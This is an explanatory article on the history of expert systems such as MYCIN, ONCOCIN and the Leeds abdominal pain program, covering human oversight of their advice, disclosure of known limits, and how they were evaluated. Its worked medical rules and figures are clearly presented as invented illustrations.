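# Human oversight of expert systems and trust in software with known limits

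## What expert systems are and why their advice was to be checked

An expert system is a computer program that uses stored specialist knowledge to give advice on particular cases. Work on the first ones began in the mid-1960s with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that helped chemists identify unknown organic compounds. By the mid-1980s companies were building them to configure computers and help search for oil. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) took the word "expert" to imply narrow specialisation as well as competence, and thought that a program often did well because its field was small.

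An expert system has two main parts, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe about MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, most of them in the form "if this is true, then conclude that". The inference engine applies those rules to a case. Because the two are separate, someone can add or correct a rule without rewriting the engine.

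The rules come from a human specialist, and extracting them is slow. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the book, recounts that the Stanford team found it useless to ask doctors for everything they knew. Instead, the team discussed particular difficult patients with the doctors, pressed them to justify each decision, and wrote down each justification as a rule that the doctors could then read and criticise. *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) reports an estimate by the computer scientist Donald Michie that one of his own knowledge bases grew by about two rules a week, including the time spent finding and correcting errors. At that pace, nobody could cover more than a small part of a field.

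### Three rules worked by hand

Suppose that a knowledge base holds three rules about urinary infections. The example is invented, and far cruder than anything a clinic would use.

- Rule 1: IF passing urine burns AND the patient passes urine more often than usual, THEN a bladder infection is likely.
- Rule 2: IF a bladder infection is likely AND a test strip shows signs of bacteria in the urine, THEN the patient needs an antibiotic.
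- Rule 3: IF the patient needs an antibiotic AND is not allergic to trimethoprim, THEN advise trimethoprim for three days.

A 30-year-old woman sees a doctor about burning and frequent urination. The engine works backwards from its goal of giving advice. Only Rule 3 ends in advice, and it depends on whether the patient needs an antibiotic, which leads back to Rule 2 and then Rule 1. No rule concludes that passing urine burns, so the program prompts the doctor for that fact. The doctor confirms both burning and frequency, and Rule 1 yields a likely bladder infection. The doctor then answers that the strip is positive, so Rule 2 applies, and that she has no allergy, so Rule 3 applies. After these four questions, the screen shows trimethoprim for three days, which is sensible advice.

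If the same woman were eight weeks pregnant, her four answers and the program's advice would stay the same, but the advice would be bad. Trimethoprim interferes with folate, which an embryo needs in its early weeks, and doctors normally avoid the drug in the first three months of pregnancy. No rule mentions pregnancy, so the program would never ask about it, and the screen would look the same as before.

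*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limitations. A brittle system fails, often without warning, on cases outside the scope its designers planned for. In McCarthy's example, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera, who would most likely have died long before the course ended.

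Whoever writes the rules can repair Rule 3 by adding "and is not pregnant", but the next patient has a fever and a pain in her side, which suggests that the infection has reached a kidney, in which case three days of tablets is too little. Rule 3 then needs another condition, and then another. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, warned that whoever writes a rule-based system has to anticipate how each rule will interact with every other, and that new knowledge often interferes with existing knowledge. Three rules make only three pairs, but the 450 rules that Buchanan counted in MYCIN make 101,025. The rules in most of those pairs presumably never affect each other, but someone has to find out which ones do.

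### Why a specialist was to review the advice

The brittleness of expert systems raises two questions that people have debated for half a century: why a specialist should review the advice before anyone acts on it, and what could make it right to trust a system whose developers know it is limited.

Oversight here means that a qualified person reviews a system's advice and can reject or change it before it takes effect. The simplest argument for it is that the reviewer has facts the program lacks. The doctor in the example can see or ask whether the woman is pregnant. Nothing in the program's output indicates that the question matters, which was typical of the period. Buchanan, himself a builder of expert systems, included "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" in his list of what the technology then offered, and Bobrow and colleagues noted that knowledge bases often did not specify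 the limits of what they contained. A person therefore had to supply the warning. McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had some and understood the program's limitations. This was a large condition to meet, but it also made the programs much easier to build, since their developers could leave out whatever a doctor would notice anyway.

A separate argument concerns the user's responsibility. Buchanan wrote that users will often be accountable for what they do on a program's advice, and therefore need to understand the basis for it. Schwartz and colleagues likewise held that a program, like any consultant, must justify its conclusions to the physician responsible for the patient. On this view, a recommendation without reasons is not enough, however accurate the program has been, because the doctor who signs the prescription has nothing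 to assess.

Both arguments depend on the reviewer being able to tell good advice from bad, which makes the case for oversight weaker than it first appears. People consult an expert system because they are unsure of the answer. Common sense will catch absurd advice, but a doctor who had never learned about trimethoprim and pregnancy would find nothing odd in the recommendation above. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking, makes wrong advice even less likely to be caught. McCarthy was less worried. Some specialists had told him that MYCIN was unfit for ordinary use because it could not detect its own limitations, and he suspected that this view partly reflected a habit among programmers of assuming their users are idiots. Experiments are needed to show how well doctors catch wrong advice, and neither side had much experimental evidence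 in 1984.

### Rules that people can read, and language models

The three-rule program is easy to review because its whole knowledge base fits on a page. A reviewer who searches it for the word "pregnant" and finds nothing has found a limit before it affects a patient. When the program explains its advice, it shows the rules it has just applied, so the explanation is a record of the reasoning.

A large language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Unlike an expert system, it holds its knowledge in billions of numbers adjusted during training, so nobody can read that knowledge as rules or search the rules for a missing condition. If a doctor asks for a reason, the model will generate one as it generates any other text, and the reason may not match the computation that produced the advice. Researchers can trace parts of that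 computation, but they cannot print out the model's medical knowledge for a specialist to check line by line, as the Stanford doctors did with their system's rules.

Language models have some advantages over rule-based systems. A current model would very probably mention pregnancy in the example above, because so much medical text does, and it can usually respond to questions outside a tiny vocabulary. But its limits are harder to identify. Developers have to find them by trying cases, and a user may get little help from the model's own signals. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the lack of reliable uncertainty estimates among the things that lead people to rely on language models too much.

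Rules were also less transparent than they looked. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the Stanford book, concedes that a program with nothing but uniform rules cannot distinguish a causal link from a statistical correlation, or a definition from a rule of thumb, because all of them are written in the same "if" and "then" form. Schwartz and colleagues similarly complained that rules capture the surface behaviour of experts and leave out the reasons for it. So a doctor reading Rule 2 learns what the program will do with a positive strip, but must learn elsewhere whether a positive strip is good evidence of infection.

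### Relying on a program and trusting the people behind it

Philosophers commonly distinguish trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses the example of an alarm clock. Its owner relies on it and may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed anyone. People can be betrayed, or at least let down, only by those they trusted. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) uses the example of a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday. He relies on her to do so again, but it would be strange to say he trusts her as a patient trusts a doctor of fifteen years' standing.

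Hatherley concludes that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. The software has no goodwill towards the patient and cannot bear an obligation. If it misses a fatal disease, we look for someone else to blame, such as the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, goes further and argues that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build such systems so that people are accountable for them.

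This use of the word is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "risk-assessment" theories, in which trusting someone just means judging that the risk of relying on them is low. That definition seems to allow trust in a program, although critics object that it erases the distinction between trust and reliance. Experimenters draw that distinction differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) broadly treats trust as a user's attitude towards a system and reliance as what the user does case by case, so a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

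The philosophers' distinction is more useful for judging expert systems because it draws attention to the developers. The doctor relies on the three-rule program, but she trusts its developers to have told her what they left out. If they knew that the program didn't account for pregnancy and didn't tell her, she has good reason to feel betrayed. If they never thought of pregnancy, her complaint is that they were careless. Known limits are weaknesses that the developers are aware of, whether or not the users are. Developers therefore have a duty to disclose known limits that they don't have for undiscovered ones.

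*Raising the Standards of AI Products* (Bundy and Clutterbuck, 1985) proposed a code of practice that set out what that duty includes. Sellers would describe a product's scope, limitations, reliability and known bugs, the consequences of its failure and the skill its user needs, as accurately as the state of the art and their own knowledge allowed. They would have to do more than avoid false claims, because words such as "understand" are so vague that almost any claim using them can be defended. An international association of companies would hear complaints and could expel offenders, so membership would give customers some assurance of quality.

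Bundy and Clutterbuck recognized that a seller might object that a full account of the limits would give away trade secrets. They also saw that the burden of proof would fall on the customer, since the association would act only on complaints. They thought this acceptable because most customers at the time were AI practitioners to some degree and could investigate a product themselves. A family doctor does not have the expertise to do this, and a patient is even less likely to.

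### Verification, validation and two measures of accuracy

Developers can disclose only the limits they have found, and finding them requires both verification and validation. Verification means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that a program meets its written specification. Validation means showing that it does what its users need on real cases. The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

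The three-rule program depends on four yes-or-no answers, which allow sixteen combinations. A tester could run all sixteen in a few minutes and confirm that the program advises trimethoprim in exactly one of them, as the specification requires. Verification would then be complete, but the pregnant woman would still get the wrong drug, because the specification doesn't mention pregnancy. To discover that, someone has to try the program on real patients, ideally in a field test, which is a trial in the setting where the system is meant to be used. Buchanan wanted developers to create an equivalent of the clinical trials that new drugs undergo. He thought empirical proof was the best they could hope for, and that sometimes they could point only to actual use.

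When a program makes a diagnosis, such trials often report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Suppose that 1,000 patients try a program for detecting bladder infections, with these invented results:

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
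| Program reports infection | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Program reports no infection | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is 810 out of 900, also 90%. Neither figure means much without the other, since a program that reported an infection in everybody would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

Even together, the two percentages do not show how likely a positive report is to be right. Of the 180 patients with a positive report, only half are infected. If the program moves to a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 have the infection, and both percentages hold, it will correctly identify 9 people and wrongly report an infection in 99, so only one positive report in twelve will be right. The same program's advice would be much less useful there, which is one reason why a good result in one hospital does not show that the program will work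 well in another. Neither percentage would reflect the error over pregnancy, because the woman did have a bladder infection and would appear in the table as a success.

### Why so many early cases were medical

Medicine attracted the builders of expert systems partly because other methods had disappointed there. Researchers in the 1960s had tried flow charts, Boolean algebra and decision analysis on diagnosis, but Schwartz and colleagues judged that these had little or no practical value outside extremely narrow areas. Attention then shifted to how experienced clinicians solve problems. In explaining the choice of subject, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* notes that much of the judgement clinicians use is hard to reduce to a formula but can be written fairly easily as an if-then rule. There was also a practical need, as the Stanford group found considerable evidence that physicians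 frequently erred in choosing drugs for infections, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*.

Yet Schwartz and colleagues observed that nearly all the successes of rule-based systems up to 1987 came outside medicine. One was R1, which configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Bobrow and colleagues report that the early version kept making mistakes and the company almost cancelled it three times, but it grew from roughly 750 rules to about 3,500 and came to handle more than 97% of orders for one line of machines. Digital could improve R1 while using it because a bad configuration usually meant only a delay while the missing parts arrived. If a hospital tried out a diagnostic program in the same way, the program's mistakes could harm patients.

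## MYCIN: a program designed to be questioned by physicians

A doctor treating a severe infection often has to choose antibiotics a day or two before the laboratory can identify the organism. MYCIN advised on that choice. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford began work on it in 1972, first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. They expected the doctor to remain responsible for the prescription, so they gave the program commands that let her inspect its reasoning before accepting the advice.

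In a consultation, MYCIN first worked out which of 120 organisms the treatment should cover, then looked for a drug or combination of drugs that would cover them with few side effects. The doctor usually had to answer 50 or 60 questions.

### Working backwards from a goal

According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978), the knowledge base grew to about 500 rules. Rule 36 is typical: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is Bacteroides.

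MYCIN worked backwards from its goal, like the invented program for urinary infections. If the doctor could not answer a question, it dropped the rule that needed the answer and went on to the next. It also scanned each rule in advance, because if one condition was false, there was no point in settling the others.

Unlike the invented program, which reached its advice by a single path, MYCIN followed every relevant rule. It did this because several organisms may explain the same signs, and the treatment has to cover all the serious candidates. Its developers therefore needed a way to add up evidence.

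### Certainty factors

The specialists who supplied the rules seldom claimed that one finding proved another. They used phrases such as "lends credence to", as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the Stanford book, recalls. The team attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number running from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. For a rule with several conditions, MYCIN took the factor of the least certain condition and multiplied it by the strength of the rule. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, it combined them as

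X + Y × (1 − X)

The second rule thus closes part of the gap that the first has left between X and certainty.

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* lets readers check this arithmetic on a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis. Rule 545 gives E. coli a strength of 0.75 if six conditions hold. MYCIN had put one of them, that the infection is bacterial, at 0.98, apparently the lowest of the six. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.735, which the typescript shows as 0.74. Rule 557 then raised the figure to 0.93. The typescript doesn't print that rule's strength, but another 0.75 would fit: 0.735 + 0.735 × 0.265 = 0.93.

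Contrary evidence caused trouble at first. The original method added up the support for a conclusion, added up the evidence against it, and subtracted. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the support to 0.999, and one contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so a single rule could cancel all the others, and this occasionally led to wrong conclusions. From about 1977 the program used a different formula for factors of opposite sign:

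(X + Y) ÷ (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

For the same evidence this gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.99, and the conclusion survives.

Another weakness was that ten rules of strength 0.2 combine to 0.89, even if they all reflect the same fact. The factors also mixed an organism's likelihood with the danger of missing it. In the typescript, a rule gives the bacterium Pseudomonas a factor of 0.5 in a badly burned patient, which a doctor could misread as an even chance. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the team weighted such rules upwards because Pseudomonas is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics.

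Barclay Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), compared MYCIN's certainty factors with probability theory and found that they rested on assumptions that could fail badly in other fields. The developers accepted much of this and conceded that there would have been reason to doubt MYCIN if it had needed to name one best diagnosis. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later set out the method's limitations and recommended belief networks, which look similar but have a firm basis in probability.

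In practice, the exact value of a rule's factor mattered little. In 1979 two members of the group, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases with every rule's factor rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three, probably because one drug often covers many organisms. So it was usually more useful for a reviewer to ask whether a rule belonged in the program at all than to dispute whether its factor should be 0.7 or 0.8.

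### The WHY and HOW commands

The same typescript shows how a physician could question MYCIN. When MYCIN prompted for whether the patient had caught meningitis in hospital, the user typed WHY instead of answering. The screen displayed Rule 545, with five conditions marked as established and the sixth awaiting the answer, followed by the organisms the rule would then support and the name of the doctor who wrote it. The user typed HOW and the number of the condition that the infection was bacterial, and the screen listed the seven rules behind that conclusion. Typing HOW for the condition about age brought up the user's own answer that the patient was 34. Typing WHY twice in a row moved the explanation up a level, from the current rule to the goal it served.

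After the consultation, a doctor could also ask in simple English why the program had rejected an organism. In van Melle's example, MYCIN had not pursued streptococcus because the relevant rule required a round organism and this one was known not to be round. Some rules carried a justification and a journal reference, which the user could display.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts would accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. MYCIN's explanation commands also helped with oversight, since a doctor could use them to find that she had mistyped the patient's age, and a specialist to find a rule she disagreed with.

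She could not find out why the rule was true unless someone had typed in a note. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* explains that this was because MYCIN's rules condensed models of disease that the program did not contain. The developers discovered how much was missing when they tried to use the same knowledge base to teach students. They had assumed that knowledge good enough for expert advice would be good enough for teaching. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that they were wrong, because students could not see how the rules fitted together. A family doctor reading Rule 545 for the first time was in a similar position. The commands also could not reveal a missing condition, such as pregnancy in the urinary example.

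### Two evaluations that everyone knew were of a computer

The group tested the quality of MYCIN's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation* reviews all three tests and is unusually frank about what went wrong in the first two.

For his 1974 dissertation, Edward Shortliffe had five Stanford specialists review MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with blood infections. They approved just under 75% of it. They also complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout of questions and answers, and they seemed to judge a computer more strictly than they would have judged a colleague. Critics objected that all five specialists came from Stanford, where MYCIN was built.

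The second study used ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, and gave them the patients' charts. The team paid them a small fee to speed up their reviews, but some took more than a year. Approval was again about 75%, although the developers had improved the rules in the meantime. The reviewers still knew they were assessing a computer, and one objected that it lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

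The developers had hoped MYCIN would score 90% before they allowed clinical use, so its 75% disappointed them. But they did not know what a human specialist would have scored, which made the figure almost impossible to interpret.

### The blinded test of 1979

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) made that comparison in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, with at most three viral cases. The team wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without modifying the program.

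Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same summaries. They could use any textbook and take as long as they liked. Their eight prescriptions, MYCIN's advice and the treatment the hospital had actually given made ten prescriptions for each patient. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then received the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. Each evaluator first wrote down their own treatment and then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable, giving 800 ratings.

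| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five of eight evaluators | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
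| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, so it is reasonable to conclude that it did as well as the Stanford specialists on these cases. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes a later analysis of the same data that also scored the eight evaluators against one another. Four of them scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN.

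In that analysis, any two evaluators judging the same prescription disagreed about whether it was acceptable roughly four times in ten, which explains why no score was high. A few evaluators rejected a treatment identical to their own or rated the same treatment differently for different prescribers. Disagreement among evaluators also explains the three cases in which MYCIN failed to win a majority. In each, it prescribed penicillin alone, but at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism.

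The last column of the table shows whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found, which is a harder test. Five of the seven misses concerned a single patient with tuberculous meningitis. Only five prescribers missed anything, so all five, including the two best-rated faculty specialists, must have missed the tuberculosis. The drugs MYCIN chose covered it. Yu and colleagues mention a subtle clue to that diagnosis, a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission, and remark that a rare disease is never forgotten once someone has entered it in a program.

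Avoiding misses is not enough either. The doctors who treated the patients also missed nothing, but they did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, when one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the main limitation, and ten cases without a miss cannot show that misses are rare. They defended their choice of hard cases by saying that consecutive admissions might not have tested the program fully. They also left open whether doctors would accept MYCIN, whether it would improve patients' care, what it would cost and what its legal implications were.

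The study was also limited because it tested MYCIN alone, although its developers meant it to work with a physician who could reject its recommendations. The program worked from prepared summaries, so the test did not show what would happen if a tired doctor overlooked a sign or typed it in wrongly. No one reviewed the program's advice before the evaluators scored it.

### Why it never entered routine care

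MYCIN worked, and its developers could have tried it on hospital wards with little extra effort. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that they chose not to because they knew doctors would reject it for reasons the developers called mundane.

Doctors who wanted advice had to find a free terminal, log on and type. Many of the answers they typed were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and when it was busy a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Doctors could not volunteer the fact they thought most important and had to wait until the program prompted them for it. Most were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for help, though the team had evidence of frequent errors.

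The developers had their own reasons too. The two specialists who had supplied much of the medical knowledge were leaving Stanford, and money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find. The researchers had also found flaws in the design and preferred to start over. In late 1978 they stopped developing MYCIN and kept it for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years, new antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins had changed the treatment of many common infections and made MYCIN's stored advice out of date.

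The developers' account does not support the common claim that fear of legal liability kept MYCIN out of hospitals. Their list of obstacles does not include liability, and *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions it to argue that a program has to explain its advice, because a doctor who prescribes without understanding the alternatives may be negligent. Doctors did not seem especially alarmed either. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked physicians whether computer advice would cause serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice claims. The average answer was 0.32 on a scale from −2 (very likely) to +2 (very unlikely), on the unlikely side of neutral.

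Liability might still have become an obstacle later. The project ended before any hospital had to decide who would pay for a mistake, and Yu and colleagues had listed the legal questions as unanswered. But the developers' account is fairly credible, because they blamed a slow program that was awkward to use when blaming the lawyers would have made them look better.

### Who supplies the common sense?

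In McCarthy's cholera example, MYCIN recommended only tetracycline, which was a different kind of failure. McCarthy noted that the program had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. Its rules therefore could not account for a patient dying during treatment. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the patient's diarrhoea also needed treating and to look elsewhere for how to do it.

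*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* began as a lecture, and its last section, *Common Sense Reasoning*, includes the audience discussion. One questioner argued that, for safety, at least two of the three actors (the program, the physician and the patient) must have common sense. McCarthy replied that with MYCIN "the physician is supposed to supply the common sense". He thought it was unclear whether the program also needed some.

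His division of labour works well for cholera. A doctor who has diagnosed the disease has seen the diarrhoea, and replacing lost fluid is basic medicine. MYCIN left out fluid replacement, but she already knew to do it and had not consulted the program about it.

It works less well for out-of-date drugs. In 1983 MYCIN would still have been recommending the antibiotics of 1978, which would not have looked absurd because they had been good advice five years earlier. A specialist who followed the journals would have noticed, but Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN would be most valuable to a physician with limited experience of the infection, who was much less likely to know about the new drugs.

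Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so the program did not cover it. If a doctor typed the name of the new bacterium, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response", which at least warned her that the case was outside its scope. If the laboratory had not yet identified the bacterium, she had no name to type, and MYCIN would have chosen among the organisms on its list. The result would have looked like any other advice.

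Some errors would have come from typing mistakes. McCarthy also deliberately told MYCIN that a specimen of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and the program accepted it. A doctor who had mistyped the patient's sex might have missed the contradiction. The HOW command could help, because it traced a conclusion back to the answers she had given.

A physician can be expected to notice a gap in the program's knowledge when she can get the missing fact from her patient or her ordinary training. Common sense is not much use when the gap is in the specialist knowledge she consulted the program for. A note on the screen giving the date of the last revision, or the diseases the program did not cover, would have helped her more.

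A reviewer may also reject good advice. In the 1979 test, two of the eight outside specialists rejected the drugs MYCIN recommended for tuberculosis in one case, probably the same patient whose tuberculosis five prescribers had missed. A doctor able to overrule the program might have done the same. This is perhaps the best argument for having the program explain its advice. If it had shown her that a week of headache pointed to tuberculosis, she might have reconsidered.

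### What physicians said they wanted

The developers had believed from the start that doctors would insist on explanations, but for years they had only intuition to support this. Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians on the question in 1980. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were among 149 faculty members and affiliated local doctors who received the questionnaire. All 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements for an advice program from −2 to +2.

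A program's ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42. Being available at any time and place scored 1.14, and common sense scored 0.75. The requirements that a program never make an error in planning treatment and never make a wrong diagnosis scored near the bottom, at −0.25 and −0.45. The idea that its advice should become the standard for acceptable practice scored lowest, at −0.80.

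The doctors may still have cared about accuracy. "Never" is a demand no human colleague could meet, and Teach and Shortliffe took the answers to mean that physicians would accept a program as reliable as a human expert if it could also explain itself. A doctor who expects some wrong advice has good reason to want to see the reasoning behind it.

The sample was narrow, since nearly everyone in it had some connection with a university and more than half had signed up for a course on the subject. Teach and Shortliffe cautioned that they could not generalise with certainty to physicians across the country, yet they wrote in their recommendations that there was no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. But in their own survey, doctors in private practice had lower expectations of such systems than academics did, which is a reason to expect a difference. The survey recorded what doctors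 thought would make them accept a program, so it could not show whether explanations would help them catch its mistakes.

### ONCOCIN in the clinic

The Stanford group chose its next problem with MYCIN's failure in mind. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for patients enrolled in clinical experiments, and doctors in the Stanford oncology clinic began using it in May 1981. Each experiment followed a written protocol, often 40 to 60 pages long, and a large cancer centre might run 30 to 60 experiments at once. According to *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, 1981), doctors in a busy clinic tended to rely on memory, so some patients received the wrong dose for their protocol.

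The rules came largely from these documents, and the team also had software to check the rules for gaps and conflicts. One rule covers a patient restarting treatment after the doctors have broken off a cycle. If the blood counts do not call for a reduction, the new dose is 75% of the previous one. An oncologist could judge such advice against the protocol itself, a standard that a doctor consulting MYCIN about an unidentified infection did not have.

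The developers also had ONCOCIN take over work that doctors were already doing. After examining a patient, the doctor filled in an on-screen form that imitated the clinic's paper record, in any order she liked. Only the two blood counts and recent radiation treatment were compulsory. Filling in the form took five to seven minutes, and half an hour's training was enough. By the time she finished, the program had usually worked out a recommendation, shown with a brief justification, which she could accept or change. The training sessions stressed that the physician made the final decision. The program recorded every change so that others could review it later.

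According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, doctors soon came to dislike being interrupted by extra questions and having to justify every change to a dose, even when they had only rounded it to suit the size of a pill. The team moved the questions to a later part of the form and made them optional. The oncologists on the project then set a range for each drug within which a change needed no explanation. A small printer made the program noticeably more popular by producing the notes of each visit, which doctors would otherwise have had to dictate.

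The group was also experimenting with a version in which the doctor decided on a treatment plan and entered it before seeing any advice. The program would then comment only if it rated her plan significantly worse than its own.

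## The Leeds abdominal pain program: testing in working hospitals

MYCIN's evaluators scored its advice on written case summaries, and no doctor on a ward had to act on it. In 1971, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at Leeds began testing their program on the ward, with emergency patients whose surgeons were still deciding what to do. The program advised on acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that had started within the past week.

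If a surgeon waits too long to operate on an inflamed appendix, it may perforate, or burst. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006), a review for the National Health Service, gives death rates of 1.7% with a perforated appendix and 0.3% without. But a surgeon who operates too readily operates on people who do not need surgery. About half of hospital patients with acute abdominal pain have "non-specific" pain, which usually goes away without anyone finding a cause.

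### From past patients to probabilities

The Leeds program used a table of frequencies as its knowledge base and had no if-then rules. To build the table, the team counted how often each symptom and sign occurred in each of seven conditions, one of them non-specific pain. *Clinical Presentation of Acute Abdomen* (Staniland, Ditchburn and de Dombal, 1972) described 600 patients at two Leeds hospitals, about a third of whom had at least one feature atypical of their disease.

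Specialists could have estimated the frequencies from memory, much as they supplied the strengths of MYCIN's rules. In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) compared such estimates with data from real cases, testing the program on 472 new patients. The program was right 91.1% of the time with data from 600 cases and 82.2% with the estimates of six clinicians, according to *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, a review for the US Navy by Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979). They also cite a study in which estimates did as well as records, so data from real cases may not always give better results.

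Doctors recorded their findings on a printed form and later read a list of probabilities. Both were in plain English, so the doctors needed no knowledge of computing, but the words on the form had to mean the same thing to everyone. The Leeds doctors disagreed badly when they first compared their findings, but *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the disagreement fell quickly once they had settled on definitions.

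To turn the findings into a diagnosis, the program used Bayes' theorem:

P(disease | symptoms) = P(symptoms | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(symptoms)

The left side is the probability of the disease given the symptoms. P(disease) is how common the disease is among such patients before anyone examines them, and P(symptoms | disease) is how often people with the disease have exactly this combination of symptoms. No hospital can count every combination, because the 36 items on the Leeds form would allow about 69 billion even if each had only two possible answers. The program therefore multiplied the frequencies of the separate symptoms. This is correct only if the symptoms are independent, meaning that among people with the same disease, having one symptom does not change the probability of having another.

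Suppose that there are only two possible diseases and three symptoms, with these invented frequencies:

| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of past patients | 40% | 60% |
| Pain has moved to the lower right | 60% | 20% |
| Nausea | 80% | 40% |
| Vomiting | 60% | 30% |

A patient arrives with all three symptoms. Multiplying down each column gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.1152 for appendicitis and 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0144 for non-specific pain. Appendicitis accounts for 0.1152 of the 0.1296 total, so the program gives it a probability of 89%.

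But people who vomit have nearly always felt nausea first. If they always have, then nausea adds no information once the doctor knows about the vomiting, and the program has counted one piece of evidence twice. Without the nausea row, the products are 0.144 and 0.036, and the correct probability is 80%.

Here the program is too confident but still ranks the diseases correctly. For a patient with nausea and vomiting whose pain has not moved, it ranks them incorrectly. Using 40% and 80% for the unmoved pain, it calculates a 57% probability of appendicitis, when the correct figure is 40%. MYCIN's certainty factors had the same weakness when several rules reflected one fact.

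### The trial of 1971

From January to December 1971, the Leeds team followed 304 emergency patients in one surgical unit. A registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, examined each patient, and the team entered the registrar's findings into the computer. They kept the result from the surgeons because it might have influenced treatment. They then compared every diagnosis with the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation. They published the results in the British Medical Journal in April 1972.

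| Source of diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

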